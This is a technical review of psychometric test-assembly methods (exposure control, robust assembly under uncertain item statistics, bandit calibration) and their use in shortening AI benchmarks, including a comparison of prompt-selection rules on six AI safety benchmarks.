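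He, Diao and Hauser (2014) tested all three heuristics against the shadow test in *A Comparison of Four Item-Selection Methods for Severely Constrained CATs*. The shadow test measured most accurately and handled the constraints best. The heuristics did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or in meeting minimum requirements, but the weighted penalty model managed the constraints as a whole considerably better than the other two. The researchers also had to add two modified versions of the priority index, because the original can stop working properly mid-test. The index is a product, so this could happen, for example, if every remaining item belongs to some category that is already full. Every index would then be 0, and the method would have no basis for choosing.

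The shadow test's advantage is to be expected, because a shadow test consists of actual items from the bank that complete the test. A heuristic selects the next item by its effect on running totals, and good totals do not ensure that the bank contains items to complete the test.

### Limiting how often an item appears

Adaptive selection repeatedly picks the same informative items. Test-takers can memorize these and pass them on, so agencies limit each item's exposure rate, the share of test-takers who see it. The average rate is test length divided by bank size, or about 7 percent for 50 items out of 753, whatever the selection method, so exposure control can only shift use from heavily used items to rarely used ones.

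The simplest methods select items partly at random. One of these, the randomesque method (Han, 2018, *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*), picks at random from a few of the most informative items. This spreads out item use but does not guarantee any particular limit on how often an item is used.

Sympson and Hetter's 1985 method, which became the industry standard, aims to limit the share of test-takers who receive each item. After the computer selects an item, it runs a lottery to decide whether to give it to the test-taker. If the computer selects an item for 70 percent of test-takers and the limit is 25 percent, the item's probability of passing the lottery should be 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. But each time an item fails the lottery, the computer picks a replacement, which raises the replacement's rate. The agency therefore has to simulate the whole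 testing programme repeatedly and adjust the probabilities until all the rates settle below the limit.

Van der Linden and Veldkamp moved the lottery to the start of the test. For each person, it decides which items are eligible, and the program for the shadow tests gets the constraint x_i = 0 for every item that is not. After each test the computer updates the probability of eligibility for every item. As long as the program always has a solution, the rule is

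new probability = old probability × limit / exposure rate so far,

with a maximum of 1. An item that has been eligible for everyone and has reached 70 percent of test-takers drops to a probability of 0.36. If its rate later falls below 25 percent, the probability rises again. The agency needs no simulations beforehand, and it can remove a leaked or faulty item from the bank at any time because the other probabilities adjust by themselves. If the lottery ever excludes so many items that no valid test remains, the computer ignores the exclusions for that person, and later updates make up for the extra exposure.

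For questions that share a passage, van der Linden and Veldkamp recommend running the lottery on the passage. No question can be seen by more people than its passage is, so a limit on how many people see the passage also applies to each of its questions.

They tried the method on simulated 50-item adaptive LSATs, half as long as the paper version, with 433 constraints and an exposure limit of 25 percent. The 10,000 simulated test-takers were spread evenly over nine ability levels from −2 to 2. Without exposure control, 38 of the 353 stand-alone items and passages went well over the limit, averaging 70 percent. With control, none exceeded it by more than one percentage point, and the rates had nearly settled after the first 1,000 test-takers. The program had a solution every time.

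The effect on the accuracy of the ability estimates was negligible. Van der Linden and Veldkamp attribute this to the small number of extra constraints, about 17 per person by their count. Their eligibility rule implies a few more, because an item with a rate of 70 percent has to be ineligible for 64 percent of test-takers, and 64 percent of 38 is about 24. Both numbers are small compared with the 433 constraints already in the program.

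An item can satisfy a limit on its overall rate and still be used heavily within one group. In this simulation, an item shown to everyone at two of the nine ability levels and to nobody else would have a rate of 22 percent, which is within the limit. If those were the two highest levels, a strong candidate could learn the item from another strong candidate and be certain to see it. Van der Linden and Veldkamp note that an agency can run the same lottery separately at each ability level, which prevents this but requires separate counts for every level.

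### An adaptive bank built from fixed tests

Exposure control and the blueprint both depend on what is in the bank. Item writers tend to produce banks in which some content areas have few items that are informative at certain ability levels. If nearly all the geometry items are hard, for example, an adaptive test has to give weak students geometry items that reveal little about them in order to meet the blueprint. If only a few geometry items are easy, those will be overused.

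An agency can divide a large master bank into smaller ones and rotate them, so that no single bank stays in use for long. Each smaller bank still needs a suitable mix of content and information. Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden divided an LSAT bank this way in *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing*, using a model inspired by Gulliksen's method of dividing a test into matched halves.

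*Assembling a computerized adaptive testing item pool as a set of linear tests* (2006) offers a way to obtain that mix. An integer program selects the adaptive bank from the master bank as a set of complete fixed tests. Each test must meet the full blueprint, and the program maximizes the tests' information at a well-chosen set of ability levels. Nobody takes these fixed tests, but they ensure that the bank holds informative items in the combinations the blueprint requires. A bank made of ten such tests with no items in common could give everyone a valid test while exposing each item to only 10 percent of test-takers, so the computer never has to overuse an item to meet the blueprint.

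The program selected an item bank from an LSAT master bank. With this bank, the errors in the ability estimates were nearly the same size across the ability scale, and the exposure rates of all the items met their target.

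## Tests assembled from uncertain item statistics

The methods described so far treat each item's difficulty and discrimination as known, but an item bank contains only estimates from a limited number of test-takers, some too high and some too low. These errors would largely cancel out in a test of randomly chosen items, but they don't in an optimized test, because an item is more likely to rank among the most informative if its discrimination has been overestimated.

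Suppose a bank has ten items, each with a difficulty of 0 and a true discrimination of 1, so each gives 0.25 units of information at θ = 0. Calibration gets the difficulties right but estimates the discriminations as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. These estimates average 1, the true value. A test constructor who wants the most information at θ = 0 takes the items with the highest estimates.

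| Items selected | Predicted information | True information | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 31% |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.50 | 3% |

The overstatement is largest when the constructor selects a small part of the bank. A test of all ten items involves no selection, so the remaining 3 percent overstatement occurs because information depends on the square of discrimination.

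In this bank any three items would measure equally well, so the only harm is an inaccurate prediction. In a real bank the items differ, and a mediocre item whose estimate is too high by chance can displace a better one. A constructor who looks for the shortest test that meets a target will also stop too early. If selection overstates information by 30 percent, a test planned to have an information of 16 has 12.3, and its standard error is 0.285 instead of 0.25.

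### How large the overstatement gets

Psychometricians call this effect capitalization on chance. In simulations published in 1994, Hambleton and Jones found that the overstatement of test information grew as the calibration sample shrank and as the bank became larger relative to the test. Veldkamp, Matteucci and de Jong report in *Uncertainties in the item parameter estimates and robust automated test assembly* that with small calibration samples, the predicted information exceeded the true information by up to 104 percent. At 104 percent, a test has less than half the information its constructor expects and a standard error 43 percent larger than expected.

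Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to errors in item statistics, because the computer searches the whole bank again before every question. Van der Linden and Glas studied them in 2000 with a bank of English items from Dutch schools. Items calibrated on smaller samples, especially those of 250 people, came up more often in the adaptive tests, and items with below-average discrimination hardly came up at all. In some conditions with a very large bank, such as 1,200 items for a 20-item test, the ability estimates were less accurate than with a smaller bank, because the computer had more items to choose from whose statistics looked good by chance.

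Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, repeated the exercise with the three-parameter model. They simulated banks of 197 and 788 items modelled on a Spanish test of English grammar, calibrated them on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people, and compared adaptive tests with tests of randomly chosen items. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.99 for item difficulty. For discrimination, it was only about 0.73 when the items were calibrated on 500 people and 0.83 when they were calibrated on 1,000.

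When the larger bank was calibrated on 500 people, more than 90 percent of the items the computer chose at some middle ability levels had overestimated discriminations, compared with about half in the random tests. Between θ = −1 and θ = 2, the estimated information of the adaptive tests was about 30 percent too high after calibration on 500 people, and close to 40 percent too high in the worst case. With 1,000 people, it was 12 to 24 percent too high.

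The ability estimates were affected much less. For abilities between −0.5 and 1.5, the actual errors were about the same whichever sample Olea and colleagues used for calibration, and an adaptive test still measured ability more accurately than a test of the same length with randomly chosen items. However, the standard error that an agency would report with the score was wrong.

One remedy is to ignore discrimination and give each person the item whose difficulty is closest to their estimated ability. This nearly removed the overstatement but made the ability estimates clearly less accurate. A second method starts the test with almost random items and gives information more weight as the test goes on. It reduced the overstatement somewhat without making the ability estimates less accurate. A third method, which Willse tried in 2002, is to calibrate the bank twice on different people, select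 items with one set of estimates and calculate the standard error from the other. The second set also contains errors, but they didn't affect which items the computer chose.

### Robust assembly

Veldkamp and colleagues correct for uncertainty before selection. They draw on robust optimization, which looks for solutions that remain good if the data turn out to be somewhat wrong. An early version, by Soyster (1973), sets every uncertain number to its worst plausible value. That is too pessimistic for a test, because the items will almost never all be at their worst together. Veldkamp and colleagues therefore lower each item's information by one standard deviation:

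1. For each item, draw several hundred sets of parameters from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with the standard errors as its spread.
2. Calculate the item's information at each chosen ability level for every draw.
3. Take the value that about 16 percent of the draws fall below, which in a normal distribution lies one standard deviation under the mean.
4. Put these lower values into the integer program in place of the usual ones.

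The lower values are fixed numbers, so the program stays linear and doesn't get any larger.

Discounting discrimination estimates for their uncertainty can change which items are selected when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose item A has an estimated discrimination of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.4, and item B has 1.3 with a standard error of 0.1. At an ability equal to the items' difficulty, A has an estimated 0.56 units of information and B has 0.42. If the test constructor first subtracts one standard error from each discrimination, A drops to 0.30 and B to 0.36, so the constructor selects B.

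In the bank of ten equally good items, each discrimination estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17. Subtracting 0.17 from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the predicted information of the three top-ranked items from 1.09 to 0.80, close to the true 0.75. The subtraction roughly offsets the effect of selecting items with high estimates. A test of all ten items involves no selection, so the subtraction makes the prediction far too low, at 1.78 when the true value is 2.50. Veldkamp and colleagues also suspect that this method is too conservative for long tests, and for fixed tests they recommend it only when the test uses less than about 16 percent of the bank.

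Veldkamp and colleagues tried the method on two real banks. The first had 253 number-series items from an intelligence test. Each of 3,000 people had answered 20 of them, or about 240 answers per item. The discriminations averaged 1.14, with an average standard error of 0.21, and the most discriminating items had the largest standard errors. Optimization therefore tends to select the items with the least reliable estimates in this bank. They assembled a 20-item test for each of four ability levels, with and without the discount. The discount lowered the stated information by 37 percent at θ = −2, by 25 percent at −1 and 0, and by 20 percent at 1, but 80 to 95 percent of the selected items stayed the same. Uncertainty about difficulty had little effect on the information or the selection.

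The second bank consisted of 150 logical reasoning items from the Law School Admission Test, calibrated on 41,500 people. For a 20-item test with limits on nine item types, the discount lowered the stated information by 5 percent, but the program chose the same items. With estimates this good, robust assembly does not reduce the test's actual precision. A test that has to reach a fixed information target would need about one extra item for every 20 to make up the 5 percent.

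Neither bank can be used to show that robust tests measure better, because nobody knows the true parameters of real items. The examples show that robust assembly mainly gives an agency a more cautious statement of precision, and that calibrating items on more people would help much more than using a better solver.

### Items written by AI

Item statistics are even more uncertain for agencies that use AI to write items, because new items constantly enter the bank with little or no response data. The agency cannot learn how good these items are until people answer them. The usual solution is a separate pilot study, which costs money and lets people see the items early. Von Davier, of the language-learning company Duolingo, proposes calibrating the new items within the operational tests instead.

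The method treats test assembly as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide each evening between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might be better. Here the payout is test information, and the method assembles a 40-item form as follows:

1. Divide the bank into 15 cells, one for each combination of five content categories and three difficulty bands. The blueprint says how many items to take from each cell, between two and four.
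2. In each cell, keep the eight items with the highest score. The score rewards information, uncertain parameters and newness, and penalizes frequent use.
3. List every combination of the required size from those eight items. There are at most 70.
4. Calculate each combination's expected information and how uncertain that figure is.
5. Draw a random value for each combination from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and put the combination with the highest draw into the form.

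Because information adds up across items, each cell can be handled separately, which reduces about 10^68 possible forms to 15 short lists. If a combination's parameters are well known, the value drawn for it is always close to its mean. If they are uncertain, the value is sometimes high enough that the combination is selected for the form, and the answers then improve the estimates of its parameters. Most of the uncertainty comes from discrimination. Von Davier calculates that uncertainty about difficulty alone accounts for only 11.6 percent of the variance for new items.

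Robust assembly would penalize these items for the same uncertainty. That suits an agency that gives a test once, since it has no use for better estimates afterwards. An agency that draws thousands of forms from the same bank can instead include the items and accept a slightly worse form now, because better estimates will improve later forms.

Von Davier compared six methods on a simulated bank of 1,000 items. Each simulation ran for 500 rounds, with 500 test-takers per round. In some simulations new items kept arriving, and in some the item difficulties drifted over time. The table shows four of the methods. Concentration is 0 if the forms use all items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items get all the use. The last column gives the average reduction in the standard error of the new items' difficulty estimates.

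| Method | Information | Concentration of use | Calibration of new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random within each cell | 0.228 | 0.176 | 0.318 |
| Random, weighted by information | 0.350 | 0.422 | 0.177 |
| Integer program | 0.642 | 0.921 | 0.039 |
| Bandit method | 0.656 | 0.930 | 0.072 |

The bandit method's forms had about 2 percent more information than the integer program's. The information figures are probably averages per item, since a total of 0.228 over 40 items would mean a standard error above 2. The bandit method's forms also followed the blueprint more closely when difficulties drifted, scoring 0.963 for constraint satisfaction against 0.88 to 0.89. Assembly took 81 milliseconds per round, compared with 28.

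The two percent advantage is small and may not be real. Von Davier does not specify whether the reported information was calculated from the items' true parameters or from the current estimates. If it was calculated from the estimates, a method that seeks out uncertain items would look better than it is, for the same reason that the three-item test from the bank of ten did.

The bandit method calibrated new items nearly twice as well as the integer program, but random selection within cells did more than four times better than the bandit method. Both optimizing methods used about 120 of the 1,000 items nearly all the time, so most new items got few or no answers. Raising the weight of the exposure penalty from 0.15 to 0.40 cut this concentration by a third, but also cut information by 27 percent. An agency whose main difficulty is a stream of untested items may find it simpler to reserve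 a few places in each form for random new items and fill the rest with an integer program.

### Calibration from a few AI models

Five hundred people is a small calibration sample for an exam, but AI evaluators rarely have results on every question from that many models, and often have far fewer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had an unusually large sample of 192 models and checked how well their discrimination estimates replicated. They split the models at random into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these prompts kept on average only 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Peak information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so a prompt that keeps 28 percent of its discrimination keeps only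 about 8 percent of its peak information.

Estimates become extreme when a prompt happens to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With a hundred models and several hundred prompts, a few perfect splits will occur by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added priors, which are assumptions about typical values that pull extreme estimates back towards the middle. The top 25 prompts then kept 68 and 76 percent of their discrimination, which is much better but still leaves only about half the predicted peak information.

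Other researchers have worked with far fewer models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 12 language models' answers to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Each question therefore has at most 12 right-or-wrong results, from which their neural network, PSN-IRT, estimates four parameters: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate and an upper limit on the chance of success. Cook and Hambleton (1979) simulated human tests in *Effects of Test Length and Sample Size on the Estimates of Precision*. They included a sample of 50 people as a worst case and called it "considerably smaller than anyone should use in practice".

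In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network and three other estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle them gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a neural network can share information between questions in a way that older methods can't.

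### Averaging over the uncertainty

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added a measure of uncertainty to the same network, using 12 models and 29,309 questions. It used the Laplace approximation, which describes the uncertainty around a fitted value by a normal distribution. It then averaged each question's information over the plausible values of the question's difficulty.

Averaging reduces the differences in information between questions. A question with a discrimination of 2 and an estimated difficulty of 4 has an information of about 0.001 for a model at θ = 0. If the difficulty is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, the average is 0.024, because the question would give some information at a difficulty of 2. For a question with an estimated difficulty of 0, the same uncertainty lowers the information from 1 to 0.38. In the real data, between 21 and 88 percent of the questions had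 almost no information under the point estimates, depending on the ability level. With averaging, the share was never above 10 percent.

To compare the two criteria, Mandujano Reyes used each to select sets of 50 to 1,000 questions with the most information, ranked the 12 models on each set, and compared the ranking with the one from the full set. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.53 means that about 15 of the 66 pairs of models are in the wrong order. The table gives the results when the models are ranked by their share of correct answers. Each row has two averages for random sets because Mandujano Reyes drew these sets separately for each criterion.

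| Questions | Point estimates | Averaged information | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.780 | 0.717 | 0.788 and 0.776 |
| 100 | 0.681 | 0.813 | 0.792 and 0.832 |
| 200 | 0.532 | 0.772 | 0.883 and 0.861 |
| 400 | 0.554 | 0.862 | 0.869 and 0.861 |
| 1,000 | 0.687 | 0.870 | 0.886 and 0.895 |

A second scoring method re-estimates each model's ability from the selected questions. Across both methods, averaging beat point estimates in all 8 settings with at least 100 questions, but did not beat them in either of the 2 settings with 50. However, random selection beat the informed selection it was paired with in 19 of 20 comparisons, and lost the other by 0.001.

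Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the test rather than the selection. The full ranking comes from the same fitted model that supplies the question parameters, so almost any reasonable set of questions can reproduce it. That explains why random sets do well, with a τ of up to 0.997 when abilities are re-estimated, but not why selected sets do worse at the same easy task. It also doesn't explain why agreement in the point-estimate column falls from 0.780 with 50 questions to 0.532 with 200, since adding questions should not make the ranking worse if the task is merely easy.

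A more likely reason is that the selection ranks questions by their information at a reference ability. This gives the best test for that one ability level, but the 12 models' abilities range from about −7.4 to 6.8 on the fitted scale. Questions that suit a model in the middle are too easy for the strongest models and too hard for the weakest, so they can't rank the models at either end. A random set contains questions of every difficulty. The maximin model, which maximizes the minimum information across several ability levels, would address this and would be easy to compare on the same data.

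Overestimated discriminations may also contribute. Mandujano Reyes held discrimination fixed because the predicted probabilities became badly calibrated when both parameters varied. But Veldkamp and colleagues found the larger effect for discrimination, which also accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty about von Davier's new items. Averaging over difficulty alone leaves a question near the top of the list if its discrimination was overestimated by chance.

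The full benchmark's ranking is itself an imperfect standard, because only 2 of the 66 pairs of models clearly differ in ability, given the estimated uncertainties. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmarks with human preferences between models' answers, and reported that their smaller selected benchmarks matched those preferences more closely than the full ones did. Mandujano Reyes could not repeat that check because public leaderboards had dropped several of the older models. So selection by information may still pick questions that reflect what users care about, even though random questions reproduce the full benchmark's ranking better.

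### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

Evaluators can't easily find 500 different models, but they can sometimes learn more from each one. On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to every option. One model may give the correct option 0.95 and another 0.40, with 0.20 for each of the other three. The usual scoring counts both answers as correct and discards the difference.

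Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit one two-parameter model to both right-or-wrong results and probabilities, treating each probability as a fractional score between 0 and 1. Their simulations with 100 items started from 100 language models with right-or-wrong results. Adding 50 language models with probabilities gave slightly smaller standard errors for the item parameters than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong results. The gain depends on how much steadier the probabilities are, which they assumed and did not measure on real models.

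Adding models with right-or-wrong results to a starting set of 100 models that supplied probabilities initially made the item estimates worse, because the calculation gives the noisier results equal weight. Asking the same model again doesn't make up for a shortage of models. It reduces the noise in that model's results but doesn't show how other models would respond, and the errors in the item parameters shrink only with the square root of the number of different models.

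Takayama and Shimizu also combined two public collections of results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One collection supplied the probabilities that models gave to the correct options, and the other supplied right-or-wrong scores. Together they had 6,544 model entries, but many are variants of the same few models, so the number of independent test-takers is much smaller. For the 22 models in both collections, the right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher abilities. The two kinds of score aren't equivalent, because a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average probability of 0.6 but answers every question correctly. Differences in prompts may have added to the gap.

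For multiple-choice benchmarks and models with open weights, the shortage is less severe than the count of 12 suggests. The shortage remains for models whose providers do not reveal probabilities, and for models that reason at length before answering, since the probability of the final answer then depends on the preceding reasoning. An agent's work on a long task yields no such probability. In such cases, *Item Response Scaling Laws* uses the share of successful attempts as the fractional score, with up to 2,500 attempts per question. That many attempts may be practical for a short mathematics problem, but not for a task that takes an agent several hours.

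## A fixed set of questions from six safety benchmarks

Evaluators shorten AI benchmarks despite these uncertainties, mostly to save money. Testing a single model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, could cost more than $10,000, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) found that many questions are redundant, because models that are confident of the right answer to one tend to be confident of the right answer to another. Its method groups such questions, keeps the most central one from each group, and weights it by the group's size. Between one and thirty of these questions ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt better than random questions did, and about a dozen were enough to predict a model's answers to all the others with low error.

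Maia Polo and colleagues group questions by their item parameters instead. They run a new model on 100 of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, estimate its ability, and use the item response model to predict its chance of answering each remaining question correctly. They then combine these predictions with the observed answers to estimate the full score. Their estimate was off by about two percentage points on average. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 5,000 models to find the most informative of 28,632 questions in six benchmarks. They reconstructed the total score from the answers to the selected questions, with a typical error of 0.58 percent.

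*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed subset with an adaptive test. The computer picks each of a set number of questions only by how much information it gives about the model's ability. The test produces an estimate of that ability rather than a predicted score.

Most of this work, including that of Vivek, Maia Polo, Kipnis and their colleagues, aims to estimate what the full benchmark would have shown, whereas a testing agency wants to measure ability precisely. The two aims can conflict. Vivek and colleagues point out that a set of the most discriminating questions leaves out the very easy and very hard ones, so it no longer represents the benchmark.

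### Six benchmarks and ten held-out models

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared fixed and adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | Prompts | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories | 5,694 | 82 |
| Anthropic Red Team | People's attempts to provoke harmful answers | 1,000 | 77 |
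| HarmBench | Direct requests for harmful help | 400 | 77 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions in seven safety categories | 11,435 | 29 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | A short screening test for five areas of harm | 100 | 77 |
| WMDP (Bio) | Multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to bioweapons | 1,273 | 29 |

Each answer scores 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. In the four benchmarks where another AI model judges the answers, only the highest safety rating counts as safe. On WMDP, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model that knows little biology can score well.

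In each run, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at random and fitted the two-parameter model to the other models' results. They used the fitted parameters to choose a subset of prompts, ranked the ten held-out models on it, and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. They averaged the agreement over 70 to 100 such splits.

Their measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models is

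1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one of ten models lands four places from its proper position, and the four models it passes each shift by one, the correlation is 0.88. If the ten models form five neighbouring pairs and every pair swaps places, it is 0.94.

### Total information and summed standard errors

The simplest selection rule adds up each prompt's information at the estimated abilities of all the training models and keeps the prompts with the highest totals. Theunissen derived this ranking method from Dantzig's theorem for information at a single ability level. But a high total can come from measuring some models very precisely and others hardly at all.

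Spagliardi and colleagues' greedy rule, which they call marginal Fisher information, minimizes the sum of the models' standard errors instead. At each step it adds the prompt that most reduces

1/√I(θ_1) + 1/√I(θ_2) + … + 1/√I(θ_M),

where I(θ_m) is the information that the set chosen so far provides at the ability of training model m. The slope of 1/√I is proportional to I^(−3/2), so a little extra information reduces the standard error eight times as much for a model with a total of 1 as for a model with a total of 4.

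Suppose there are four training models, three at θ = 1 and one at θ = −1, and room for two of three prompts. Two of the prompts are hard and have the same parameters as item 5 in Baker's example, so each gives information of 1.000 at θ = 1 and 0.071 at θ = −1. The third is easy, like Baker's item 1, and gives 0.071 at θ = 1 and 1.000 at θ = −1. Summed over the four models, each hard prompt gives 3.07 and the easy one 1.21, so ranking by total information selects both hard prompts.

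| Prompts selected | Information at θ = 1 | Information at θ = −1 | Sum of the four standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard prompts | 2.00 | 0.14 | 4.78 |
| One hard, one easy | 1.07 | 1.07 | 3.87 |

The greedy rule also starts with a hard prompt, because that gives a lower sum (6.8) than the easy prompt (12.3). It then selects the easy prompt, because a second hard prompt would add little to the first. The standard error for the weakest model is 0.97 with this pair and 2.7 with the two hard prompts.

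The greedy rule avoids this kind of redundancy without using the prompts' content. If two prompts are paraphrases of the same request, their information still counts twice, because the item response model assumes local independence. The rule would pick both if enough models were at the ability level those prompts measure. Anchor Points is better at detecting paraphrases because it groups prompts on which the same models succeed and fail.

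Among psychometric methods, the greedy rule is closest to the procedure of Birnbaum and Lord. Like Verstralen's rule, it favours the ability levels with the greatest remaining need. An ability level counts for more in the sum when many training models cluster there, and this takes the place of an explicit target. De Gruijter similarly recommended more information where there are more people, but he meant the people who would take the test, whereas the greedy rule's weights depend on which training models happen to be available.

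A third version of the rule divides the prompts into four equal groups by difficulty and picks from each group in turn. It works like a blueprint with non-overlapping quotas, except that the quotas are based on difficulty instead of content.

Spagliardi and colleagues also adapted Anchor Points and a method called DISCO to right-or-wrong results, because providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities that the original versions need. Their simplified DISCO applies the classical preference for items of medium difficulty by keeping the prompts on which the training models split most evenly between safe and unsafe answers.

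### How well the short sets reproduced the rankings

The table gives the average rank correlation with the full benchmark. For every benchmark except SafetyBench, the number of prompts is the smallest tried at which adaptive selection reached 0.90, so the first row is at least 0.90 by design. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection had not reached 0.90 when Spagliardi and colleagues stopped at 3,000 questions.

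| Method | AIR-Bench, 6 prompts | Red Team, 51 | HarmBench, 17 | SafetyBench, 3,000 | SimpleSafetyTests, 20 | WMDP, 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Greedy rule | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Greedy rule with difficulty quotas | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Total information | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
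| Adapted Anchor Points | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Simplified DISCO | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

AIR-Bench is the most impressive case. Six of its 5,694 prompts gave a correlation of 0.88 with the greedy rule and 0.91 with adaptive selection, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. The advantage disappears by about 50 prompts. With 38, random selection reached 0.93, adaptive selection 0.94 and the greedy rule 0.95. An evaluator who can run 50 prompts has little reason to calibrate the benchmark first, at least for ranking models.

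On Anthropic Red Team, ranking by total information reached 0.68, below both the greedy rule's 0.87 and random selection. The likely reason is the same as in the example with four models. Sixty-seven of the 77 models answered more than 95 percent of these prompts safely, so they dominate a sum over all the models. On AIR-Bench, where no model was above 95 percent, the two rules scored nearly the same.

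The greedy rule is only slightly better than the next-best fixed sets. Across the five benchmarks on which adaptive selection reached 0.90, the greedy rule averages 0.88. Adapted Anchor Points, simplified DISCO and the quota version each average 0.87, and total information and random selection each average 0.81. Simplified DISCO needs only the share of models that answered each prompt safely, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that the rules based on item response theory are more reliable for small sets. The averages hardly support this, but the greedy rule was more consistent, with a lowest value of 0.85 across the five benchmarks, compared with 0.81 for simplified DISCO and 0.77 for adapted Anchor Points.

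### Where random selection did as well or better

On HarmBench, 17 random prompts reached a correlation of 0.92, and the greedy rule reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, random selection was the first to reach 0.90, with about 556 questions. With 3,000 questions, random selection reached 0.97, while the greedy rule and adaptive selection were still at 0.82. Selection by information helped for very short tests, with a correlation of about 0.71 at 19 questions, compared with 0.46 for random selection.

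The scoring method can't explain the SafetyBench result, because random questions scored by estimated ability also reached 0.97. The small calibration sample is a more likely cause. With ten of 29 models held out, each question's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from only 19 answers. The greedy rule then tends to pick questions whose discrimination looks high by chance, as happened when psychometricians assembled tests from small samples. WMDP also had only 19 training models, and the greedy rule did no better than random selection there. It was clearly better on AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, which had 67 or more training models. A larger sample doesn't guarantee an advantage, though, since the rule had no clear advantage on HarmBench, which also had 67.

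Spagliardi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adaptive selection will help when the discriminations in a benchmark vary widely. But WMDP and SafetyBench have the widest relative spread, and estimates from 19 models would vary widely even if the true discriminations were all equal. SimpleSafetyTests has the narrowest spread, yet selection clearly helped there.

Random selection has also done well in other studies. It beat selection by information in nearly all of the *Laplace-PSN-IRT* comparisons. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found that random sampling can compete with more complex methods. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), scores on random subsets of DrafterBench, a benchmark for agents, differed from the full-benchmark score by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 for Anchor Points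 and 4.2 for tinyBenchmarks.

The savings also depend on what the full benchmark costs. Running 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP cost Spagliardi and colleagues about $100, or less than $4 per model. A short set saves much more when people have to judge the answers.

### Adaptive tests of AI models

Three other studies compared adaptive tests with both fixed sets and random questions. They used different measures, so figures are comparable only within a row. The fixed set is tinyBenchmarks in the first two rows, a set of highly discriminating questions in the third, and the set chosen by the greedy rule in the last.

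| Study | Measure | Adaptive | Fixed set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Average error in rank, 100 questions (lower is better) | 8.7 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Average error in ability on HellaSwag (lower is better) | 0.157 with 41 questions | 0.198 with 97 | 0.240 with 100 |
| Balkır and colleagues | Agreement with the full ranking (Kendall's τ), about 20 questions per model | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
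| Spagliardi and colleagues | Rank correlation on AIR-Bench, 6 prompts | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Adaptive testing did best in every row, but its lead was much smaller over fixed sets than over random questions.

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their questions on 102 models, then followed six others through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. They checked whether results on one benchmark predicted the ranking on another that tests the same skill. Most of the improvement came from scoring by estimated ability instead of the share of correct answers, which reduced the average rank error for random questions from 16.9 to 10.6. Adaptive selection lowered it to 8.7. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, scoring random prompts by ability made almost no difference, perhaps because they compared the result with the plain score on the same benchmark. Faulty questions affect the plain score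 but tend to have less effect on ability estimates. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in a random set of 100 from MMLU and 0.01 in an adaptive set.

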